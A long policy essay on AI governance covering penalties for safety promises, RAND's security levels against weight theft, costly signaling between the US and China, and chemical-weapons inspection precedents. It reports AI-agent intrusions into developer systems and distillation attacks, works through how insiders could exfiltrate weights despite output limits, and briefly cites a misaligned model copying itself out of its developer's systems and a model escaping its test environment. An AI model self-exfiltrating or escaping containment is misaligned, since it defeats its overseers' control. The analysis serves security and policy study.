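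A law can give the government access to AI models without letting it block their release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to let the government test their models, but not to wait for approval or fix any problems the tests found. The director of the National Security Agency would share guidance, and the company would decide whether to follow it. Other senators have considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block releases, and override state AI laws.

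How much a compulsory review achieves also depends on whether there are enough reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a similar proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate models but let developers release them if it missed its deadline. Suppose the deadline is 45 days, and an agency has three teams that each need 30 days per evaluation. If six companies each submit a model at once, the agency can finish only three evaluations in time, and the other three models can be released before their evaluations are complete. A strict law might therefore change less than it seems to if the agency's budget is small.

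Reporting deadlines have a similar problem. The institute notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. A 72-hour deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also does nothing if the company isn't monitoring its own models.

The Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. In September a Republican objection blocked Warner's AI safety bill, while two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed. He promised to keep pushing for the blocked bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Few serious regulations have unanimous support, so the objection is weak evidence of how a vote would have gone.

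The midterms have improved the odds for bills like Warner's, because Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. But his bill had not become law by early December, and unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January. Someone would then have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a competing House bill built on published reports, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that hid an incident for a month could owe $30 million under that bill, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

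### Does enforcement make companies promise less?

Companies have a reason to promise less once breaking a promise can cost them money. Larger penalties deter breaches better, but they are also more likely to produce vague promises. Suppose a developer is considering a promise to test every model for 30 days, and expects a 10% chance of missing that target for an innocent reason. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the promise adds at most $100,000 to the expected cost of each launch, which a large company would hardly notice. With a possible fine of $1.5 billion, it could add up to $150 million, and the company's lawyers would suggest promising "appropriate testing" instead.

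Anthropic's behaviour partly fits this. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate compliance framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped the pledge to pause, which was in the voluntary policy. It blamed competition and weak regulation, not SB 53, so this is not good evidence that the law caused the change. But keeping two documents lets a company limit its legal duties while describing higher ambitions elsewhere. California's ban on misleading statements still covers what the company says publicly about catastrophic risk in the voluntary document.

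The usual reply is that a duty that applies to every company keeps careful ones from being undercut, so a developer can support a rule it would never have adopted alone. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 fits this argument, but it came after a scandal, when asking for regulation was also good public relations.

I find the reply convincing only for laws that require the same thing of everyone.

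SB 53 makes each company follow its own framework, so the developer with the most detailed promises has the most ways to break the law, and a rival with vaguer promises can still gain an advantage by doing less. The EU's code does better because every signatory has to consider the same four dangers and meet the same reporting deadlines, and non-signatories have to show that they achieve as much. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against fixing every test in a statute, but a legislature could still require an outside test and let a regulator design it.

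Lawmakers can also separate a minimum that every company must meet from goals that a company sets for itself. A company that missed the minimum would pay a penalty, while one that missed one of its own more ambitious goals would only have to say so promptly and truthfully. Companies could then promise more than the law requires without much legal risk.

The level of a national minimum standard matters most if it replaces state law. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to set binding standards and require independent audits, but to let states go further. If Congress replaced California's SB 53 with a weaker national rule, careful developers could be undercut by competitors that met only the weaker rule, and California could no longer require more.

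## What does a promise to protect AI models from theft require?

A company that promises to protect its AI models from theft has to decide which attackers it wants to stop, then pay for controls that can stop them. Making the promise legally binding can't replace those controls, because a court can fine a company for poor security but can't get back a model that a foreign intelligence service has copied. Even a company that intends to keep its promise probably needs a government's help to stop the most capable states.

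The 2023 promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards covered disloyal staff but didn't specify which outside attackers a company should be able to stop. A company could have kept the promise with defences that worked only against amateurs.

### What a thief could take

The weights are the most valuable target because they cost so much to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so someone who had stolen the weights could generate about 750,000 words for $5.

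A thief might instead take the company's training methods. These are harder to protect than the weights, because more employees need to know them and an engineer can memorise a model's design but not its weights. But they are less immediately useful, because the thief still needs the chips, data and money to train a model.

The last target is the model's behaviour, which an outsider can copy through its answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as collecting a model's outputs and using them to train a different model. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that six companies based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale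 AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer can block suspicious accounts, but it can't keep the model's answers secret because it sells them to customers.

Once someone has copied a model's weights, the company can't make the copy useless the way it can by changing a stolen password. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", of one of the best models of its time leaking irreversibly, citing the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of outright theft of weights as of December 2025, although a skilled spy would try to leave no evidence.

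### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Logs of who opens the weights; a second login step for sensitive accounts |
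| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; a break-in test by an outside firm |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Strict limits on who can copy weights; two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

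RAND intended the levels as a guide, not as a standard that a company could pass or fail. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

A company also can't make up for weak security in one place by spending more in another. If it guards its main data centre perfectly but a researcher leaves a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server, a thief can steal that copy.

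### What level 3 adds

Level 2 doesn't protect against employees, so much of level 3 limits what a single insider can do. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Staff with access go through extensive screening every six months, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

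Researchers still need to work with the model. One of RAND's options lets them run any code on a protected machine but limits how much data each person can take out, for example to 1 gigabyte (GB) a month. At that rate, one disloyal researcher would need about 83 years to steal a model of 1 terabyte (1,000 GB).

That figure overstates the difficulty of theft, because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. RAND warns that a model can work well with only 4 bits per weight, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a thief who takes a quarter of the weights at 4 bits each needs only one-sixteenth of the data, or 62.5 GB. One researcher would need about five years to take that much, but an outsider who took over 50 researchers' accounts, the number in RAND's example, could do it in less than six weeks.

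A limit on everyone's combined output would solve this. RAND's example is less than 1% of the model's size per year, or 10 GB here, which would stretch the theft to more than six years. But that limit would also leave each of the 50 researchers only about 17 MB a month, far below the 1 GB quota. RAND's experts disagreed about this trade-off, with some considering output limits extremely useful and others thinking they would severely harm legitimate work.

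Level 3 would affect safety research, among other work. RAND notes that popular tools for studying what happens inside a model give users full access to the weights, which level 3 forbids outside an isolated network.

### From the scale to company promises

Several companies have since promised protection against particular attackers. In its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This standard, which is close to RAND's level 3, covered criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover states that design a new attack specifically for Anthropic, and the company expected to need a higher standard later. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to RAND's levels when it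 recommended how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

Other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments have mostly let companies choose their own level of security. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to state which types of attackers they defend against, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their protections but doesn't set a level of security.

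The most detailed plan for level 5 comes from a nonprofit task force founded in March 2025. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with several years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but the draft doesn't bind either company. The task force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to.

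Under the draft, the weights sit in windowless, shielded rooms on a network with no outside connection. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and nobody can bring in a wireless device. The connection out of the protected area is physically too slow to carry the weights, so large transfers require encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. Companies also need to start years ahead, because chipmakers have to design some of the protections into the chips.

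RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. It is also hard for a company to keep a model on an isolated network while selling access to it over the internet. The draft is mainly meant for a company whose models are close to automating AI research and which would earn more by using them internally than by selling access. A company that depends on subscriptions might have to give up selling its best model if it promised level 5 for it.

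### What the incidents of 2026 showed

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, appear to be well below that standard. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December, in which two people familiar with security reviews said both companies were at or just below level 3. A speaker from the level 5 task force gave a similar estimate in an undated talk, *Security*, saying that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that a few might have started on level 4.

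Anthropic's 2025 promise didn't cover targeted attacks by states, so if the company is at level 3, it has roughly the protection it promised. If it is just below that level, it may have fallen short of its promise even against criminals and insiders.

In October, researchers from the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to reach Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). The agents got into sales, personnel and IT data, including salary details and internal messages. Anthropic said they did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic also said that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that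 it closed the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

Both companies' accounts are consistent with the weights being better protected than the rest of the business. But a foreign intelligence service could still use other company data, such as salary records and private messages, which might help it find an unhappy employee to bribe. Under RAND's level 3, suppliers that can reach sensitive material should also be as secure as the company itself. Cathedral's route suggests that at least one supplier connection was less secure.

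In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI with Claude's help.

Later that month, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that he hid the device around 28 September, two days before staff found it, and that a bag he left unattended contained a similar one, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials think the aim was to capture conversations about the company's technology. The engineer is presumed innocent, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. The charge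 concerns intercepting conversations and doesn't require prosecutors to show that he worked for a foreign government.

After an employee was arrested for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights (TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026)). The device couldn't have copied the weights, but it could have recorded executives discussing a training method or a security weakness, and limits on data leaving a server wouldn't have prevented that.

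### What only a government can supply

Companies can hire guards and buy better locks, but they lack some of the information and powers they would need against a foreign state.

**Classified warnings.** Intelligence agencies may learn about a planned attack by listening to the people planning it, and AI developers don't have access to that information. The September warning about distillation was public, so any company could act on it. A classified warning is harder to act on. If an agency discovers that a foreign service has tampered with a type of network equipment, it might tell only two employees who hold security clearances, and they would then have to get the equipment removed without telling their colleagues why.

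**Staff vetting.** The level 5 draft would have employees fill in a private version of the government's security clearance form. For the most sensitive jobs, it would add interviews with people who know the employee. But a company can't check the answers against intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, arrangements to share information, or a new law.

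**Counter-intelligence and arrests.** A company can fire a suspected spy, but it can't tap a foreign handler's phone or imprison anyone. Prosecutors won the conviction of a former Twitter manager for acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he took bribes to pass on users' information (Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*). The Justice Department credited FBI offices in four cities in its case against two Chinese nationals accused of trying to recruit American military personnel. Governments can also expel diplomats and impose sanctions, and they can hack the attackers back, which American law generally forbids companies to do.

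AI companies have tried to gain some of this expertise by hiring from American intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A former CIA officer knows how foreign intelligence services recruit people, but no longer has the agency's powers or access to its current files.

A company that accepted government help would lose some of its independence. American security clearances are generally open only to citizens, and AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. If a company reserved its most sensitive work for cleared staff, some of its best engineers couldn't do that work, and officials could remove others from it by withdrawing their clearances. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, executives have reason to worry about how officials might use that power. Tighter access would also make outside inspection harder.

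Strict security changes what it is like to work at a company, even if the government is not involved. Under the level 5 draft, employees in sensitive jobs would have to report their travel and foreign contacts to the company, and those with the most access to the weights would face restrictions after they left. Some researchers would prefer a competitor with fewer requirements, so a company that tightens security when its competitors do not may lose staff as well as time.

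### Why safety promises depend on security

A safety promise binds only the company that made it. A developer could keep its Seoul promise and never release a model that it can't make safe, but the model's weights would still be on its servers. If a thief copied them, the dangerous model would be in use even though the developer never released it.

A model that the company considers safe to sell can become dangerous if it is stolen. Some of its safeguards, such as filters, account checks and monitors, run on the developer's computers, so a thief can avoid them by running the model elsewhere. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can retrain it to comply. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that such a thief could distribute an unrestricted version widely. The developer could not switch off a stolen copy the way Anthropic was able to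 switch off two of its models within hours in June 2026.

Protection has to be in place before training produces a dangerous model, because level 4 or 5 security can take years to build. A company that waits for the test results may find that it already has weights that need it. The model itself may also be a threat, since Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as a kind of insider.

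Protection from theft matters little for a model that anyone can already download, so RAND left such models out. If a rival steals a developer's latest model, the developer also loses its lead and will find it much harder to justify precautions such as a month of government testing.

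## What makes a promise believable to a rival state?

A government can justify precautions more easily if its rival is taking them too, so each side needs a way to judge the other's promises. A promise is believable when a government that didn't mean it would have had to give up too much to make it. Political scientists call such an action a costly signal. Few statements about AI qualify, because a government that plans to hold its companies back and one that plans to race ahead can publish the same words.

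### Tied hands and sunk costs

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain bargaining power by giving up choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to take it seriously. Schelling saw that promises work in a similar way. Companies have a legal "right" to be sued, and without it nobody would lend them money, because lenders couldn't hold them to a promise to repay.

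One state usually can't sue another for breaking a promise, so something else has to make the promise believable. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can do this. They can tie their hands by making a commitment that they will be punished for abandoning, usually by voters or legislators. For example, a president who tells voters that no American company will train a certain kind of model creates a reason not to allow it later. Leaders can also sink costs by spending resources up front that they can't recover whatever happens next, as when they mobilise troops or spend $5 billion on laboratories for testing models.

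In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely, because a leader who would lose too much by backing down may have to fight.

The leaders Fearon describes want to show that they will stand firm, whereas a government that wants to reassure a rival must show that it will hold back. A sunk cost can easily give the wrong impression. If a government spends $5 billion on measuring how well models hack, a rival may conclude that the government is preparing an attack. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), using the end of the Cold War as his main case. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet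 government that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks, so it would have lost far more from the cut than Gorbachev did.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars now usually treat commitment and signalling as alternatives. A rival can be reassured by learning that a government means its promise (signalling) or that it couldn't break the promise even if it wanted to (commitment). Commitment is more reassuring in a country where a different party may win the next election.

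### Four kinds of cost

Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, added instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two mechanisms. In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example from *Decoding Intentions* | Why a rival might still doubt it |
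|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Voters may not notice or care |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Large facilities for testing and evaluation | The same facilities can help build weapons |
| Instalment costs | In the future, as the commitment continues | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres | The sender can stop paying |
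| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to offset them later | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | The sender may have wanted the investment anyway |

Instalment costs, which a government bears over time, suit a technology that changes every few months. If a government agrees to keep records of how its largest data centres use their chips and to show them to a rival, it gives up some secrecy every month. If it stops, the rival knows at once that something has changed. The rival could not detect such a change in 2027 from a laboratory that the government paid for in 2024.

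Quek tested the four mechanisms in experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Each made a signal more credible when its costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. That is encouraging for AI, because neither Washington nor Beijing is eager to accept high costs to gain the other's trust. However, an experiment can't reproduce decades of suspicion between two governments, or the intelligence agencies that advise them.

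### When does a signal reveal anything?

A costly signal has to be harder for an insincere sender to send than for a sincere one. The economist Michael Spence used this idea in 1973 to argue that employers might value a degree even if it taught nothing useful, because able students find one easier to get.

Let *V* be the value to a state of being believed. A signal separates sincere states from insincere ones when

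cost to a sincere state < *V* < cost to an insincere state.

Suppose that *V* is 10 and that the signal is opening data centres to foreign inspectors. A sincere state loses some privacy, which it values at 4. An insincere state loses the same privacy and also has to give up the secret training run it was planning, for a total loss of 15. Letting the inspectors in would leave the sincere state with a net gain of 6 and the insincere state with a net loss of 5, so only the sincere state does it.

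Suppose a state gains 10 if its rival believes its promise, whether or not the promise is sincere. If publishing a press release loses the state only 0.1, sincere and insincere states will both publish one, and the rival learns nothing. A large sacrifice can fail in the same way. If both kinds of state lose 9 by sending a signal, both will still send it. If the sincere state would lose 12 and the insincere state 20, neither will send it, and the sincere state remains under suspicion.

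The example assumes that both states gain equally from being believed, but an insincere state may gain more. If its rival slows down while it secretly continues, it could win the race outright. Suppose this makes being believed worth 18 to the insincere state. If it loses 15 by giving up its secret training run, it still comes out 3 ahead, perhaps because it can start another run after the inspectors leave. A signal can therefore stop working as the stakes of the race rise.

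### From good intentions to actual restraint

In practice, some sincere states don't send a signal and some insincere ones do, so a rival has to deal in probabilities. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.40 that a state is sincere. Sincere states send a particular signal with probability 0.9 and insincere ones with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, the rival's new belief after seeing the signal is

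(0.40 × 0.9) / (0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67.

Out of 1,000 such states, 400 are sincere and 360 of those send the signal, while 180 of the 600 insincere states also send it. Two-thirds of the 540 states that send the signal are therefore sincere. If a state stays silent, the rival's belief that it is sincere falls to about 0.09, because only 40 of the 460 silent states are sincere.

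But a rival also needs to know whether the companies will hold back. If only 70% of sincere states can make their companies comply, and insincere states never do, then companies will hold back in 252 of the 540 states that sent the signal. The rival would therefore put the probability of restraint at only 0.47.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Suppose that, compared with racing, the rival gains 10 if both countries hold back and loses 12 if it holds back alone. Holding back is then worthwhile for the rival only if it puts the chance that the other country will also hold back above 12/22, or about 0.55. A rival that puts the chance at 0.47 will keep racing even though it thinks the other government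 is probably sincere.

Better control over companies would help about as much as a signal that is much harder to fake. If only 10% of insincere states sent the signal instead of 30%, belief in actual restraint would rise to 0.60. If the signal stayed the same but sincere states could make their companies comply 95% of the time, that belief would rise to 0.63.

### When a company makes the sacrifice

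A company's restraint may also be good business. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. It gave access only to selected partners, so they could repair their own systems. An American customer could see this as a company giving up sales to prevent harm, while a Chinese official could see a powerful hacking tool that American companies and the National Security Agency could use and China couldn't.

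Delaying a release costs a developer money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Willison (2026), points out that companies recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay reduces what they recover. A delay is therefore a fairly good signal to customers and regulators, but a worse one to a rival state, because the company can keep training its next model while it waits.

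OpenAI gave another ambiguous signal in September, when Sam Altman said it would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. The delay may have been sincere, but it didn't leave OpenAI without money.

A foreign government can also hear companies and officials contradict each other about the government's role in restricting releases. When OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in June, it said that government control over access shouldn't become normal practice in the long run, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The White House denied that it approved releases at all.

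The administration sent conflicting signals. On 2 June it invited companies to submit their models for review. Three days later, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A rival would probably give more weight to the directive, because it shows that the government is prepared to lose a supplier rather than accept such limits.

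In September Dario Amodei proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, The News International, 2026). The Star reported that within weeks Trump had also rejected working with China on AI safety. Amodei can speak for Anthropic, but a rival state needs to know what the American government will allow Anthropic's competitors to do.

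CSET concludes that matching messages from government and business leaders can make a commitment more credible. Officials may still misread those messages if they don't understand the technology involved.

### The report that angered OpenAI's chief executive

A case study in *Decoding Intentions* compared how two companies signalled caution about language models. OpenAI published a system card describing the risks and limits of GPT-4, while Anthropic delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the earlier launch of ChatGPT had drowned out the message of OpenAI's safety work. They considered Anthropic's delay more credible because the company had accepted a loss of future revenue, an example of instalment costs.

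The comparison made sense in 2023, but Anthropic was a young company with little revenue to lose. In February 2026, facing much stronger competition, it dropped its pledge to pause. A company's past sacrifice is weaker evidence of what it will do once it would have to give up far more.

Toner also sat on OpenAI's board. According to a New York Times account relayed by Futurism, Altman reprimanded her in an email, saying the report put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, citing a New Yorker article with an unnamed source, says Altman then allegedly played board members against each other to force Toner out.

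The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner resigned. The report was at most one cause of the dismissal. In a 2024 interview, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024) and said the board had already been discussing his dismissal when the argument over the report began.

Altman's concern about the FTC was understandable, because regulators might treat a director's criticism as an admission by the company. Toner wrote as a Georgetown researcher, but outsiders could reasonably wonder whether she was also speaking for OpenAI. Foreign governments have the same difficulty telling whether an American executive's promise has the president's support.

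### Can a government that binds its companies also release them?

Sceptics can argue that a government with the power to restrain its companies can also lift those restraints, and the events of June 2026 support them. A Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, later lifted the controls by letter. In the letter he reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change", without specifying which circumstances, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*.

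Those restrictions were a strong signal if judged only by their cost. They cost American companies sales, and RANE warned that such moves could hand Chinese developers a victory in foreign markets. But they mainly showed that Washington could control its companies, which bears on the 70% in the example above. They gave much less evidence of whether Washington wanted to restrain those companies for China's benefit, since the directive aimed to keep the models away from foreigners.

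An executive order is also easy to undo. In December 2023, Owen Daniels discussed President Biden's order on AI in an article about the value of clear signals (CSET, *Costly signaling*, 2023). Trump revoked the order thirteen months later, on his first day in office, and the AGORA database of AI policies now lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

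Governments have nevertheless found ways to limit their own power to break promises. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes one case. English kings in the seventeenth century borrowed money and sometimes refused to repay it, as Charles II did in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxes and spending, and the Crown found it harder to dismiss judges. Because the king now had less power to default, lenders became much more willing to lend to the government, whose debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

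This didn't reassure lenders immediately. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution. The AI case also differs in an important way, because the wealthy people who lent to the Crown had allies in Parliament, whereas a Chinese ministry has no votes in Congress. American institutions will protect a promise to China only if powerful Americans also want to keep it. These might include a developer that has spent heavily on compliance and wants its competitors to bear the same expense.

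Courts can stop officials who exceed their powers, as Judge Rita Lin did within a month of the ban on Anthropic, but only if someone whose legal rights are at stake brings a case. If the government released a company from a promise to withhold a model, the company would have no reason to sue, and a rival state would have little chance of being heard. Courts could also weaken a commitment, because a company that dislikes a restriction can ask a judge to strike it down.

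A promise is better protected when a legislature writes it into law. Repealing a statute normally requires majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, and the public debate would give a rival some warning. Treaties can require advance notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, required the United States to give six months' notice before it left in 2002. That notice would be less useful to a rival if American companies had kept the chips, staff and data ready for a large training run. A government can also leave a law in place and quietly stop enforcing it.

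Foreign partners can hold a company to a promise after its own government has lost interest. If Washington told an American developer to ignore severe risks, the European Commission could still fine the developer under the AI Act. However, the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, which are the ones a rival fears most. Partners also depend on American cooperation, as Britain discovered when the White House temporarily gave its testers the lowest priority. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren argues that the administration needs a coherent strategy to keep its allies' support.

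Sceptics are right to doubt promises that depend on one official's discretion, but some promises are more believable. A rival can judge a promise by how many people would have to agree before the government released its companies from it, and by how soon the rival would find out.

### The accord as a signal

The 2026 accord does poorly on these tests, although it was mainly meant to reassure Americans. Altman told Vanity Fair that it was "much better than nothing" (Stan 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). That may be true within the United States, even if China can learn very little from it.

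| Feature | Kind of cost | Would it cost an insincere government more? | What could a rival see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public signatures | Tied hands | Slightly, if voters punish a breach | The signatures |
| Internal controls and a checking team | Sunk and instalment costs | Hardly, because a company that is racing also wants control of its models | Whatever the companies publish |
| The promise on unintended hacking | Tied hands | No, because deliberate hacking is still allowed | Break-ins that a victim or company reports |
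| An external auditor | Instalment costs | Possibly, if the auditor could report to outsiders | The auditor's name, perhaps not the findings |
| A board committee | Instalment costs | Hardly | Perhaps that it has met |
| Deadlines | Tied hands | Slightly, because they make delay easier to notice | Whether companies announce the steps on time |
| A possible future law | None so far | No | The wording of the accord |

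The accord also doesn't cover how fast companies may train new models or how powerful those models may become. Chinese officials who believed every word would learn that American companies intended to supervise themselves more carefully while they continued to compete. More careful supervision would benefit China somewhat by reducing the risk of an accident that hurts both countries. But an American government determined to win the race would want it too, since a model that breaks out of its test environment can damage American companies first.

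The promise on unintended hacking does little to reassure a rival. If an intelligence agency used an American model to break into a Chinese ministry, the accord wouldn't forbid it, because the hacking would be intended.

Oversight of the accord is unlikely to ease that worry. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that set the deadlines, and its vice chairs include Emil Michael, as Stan reports. Michael was the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic when it refused to allow all lawful military uses of Claude. These appointments make sense if the aim is to protect American security, but Chinese officials are unlikely to see the task force as a neutral overseer of restraint.

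The external auditor comes closest to a costly signal, because a company with a secret programme has more to lose from an inquisitive auditor than a company without such a programme. But under the accord, a secretive company could choose an auditor who asks few questions and keep the findings to itself.

As a rough illustration, suppose a sincere government would arrange an accord like this with probability 0.95 and an insincere one with probability 0.90. A rival that initially put the probability of sincerity at 0.40 would raise it to 0.41 after seeing the accord.

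The White House added another reassurance when it published the deadlines on 3 December, saying that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post. That may well be correct, but a government that had just learned to read its rival's messages would have every reason to say the same thing.

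## How could a rival state check what private companies do?

A rival state that doubts a government's reassurances about AI can use spies and satellites to learn what that country's private companies are doing, but it needs the government's consent to check anything more. Verification, meaning outside checks that a promise is being kept, has covered private industry before. Chemical companies helped design inspections of their own plants, and the United States voluntarily opened its civilian nuclear plants to inspectors. A plan for similar checks on biological weapons failed, partly because drug companies feared the checks would expose their secrets.

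### Chemical companies help design the inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons. Verifying compliance means inspecting ordinary factories, because they use many of the same ingredients as chemical weapons. For example, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink can become mustard agent in one step.

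Part of the American chemical industry successfully lobbied the Senate against ratifying a 1925 ban on using chemical weapons, but by 1978 the industry's main trade association supported a complete ban. The Office of Technology Assessment's report for Congress, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), explains that the association's members no longer made chemical weapons and preferred shaping a treaty to having one imposed on them. After the public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam, they also knew that opposing a ban would look bad.

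The chemical companies mainly wanted to protect trade secrets, such as the temperature at which a reaction works best. In return, they agreed to report their production and admit foreign inspectors. The industry association's president told a Senate hearing in April 1997 that the industry had helped write the inspection procedures and had repeatedly tested them, according to the hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

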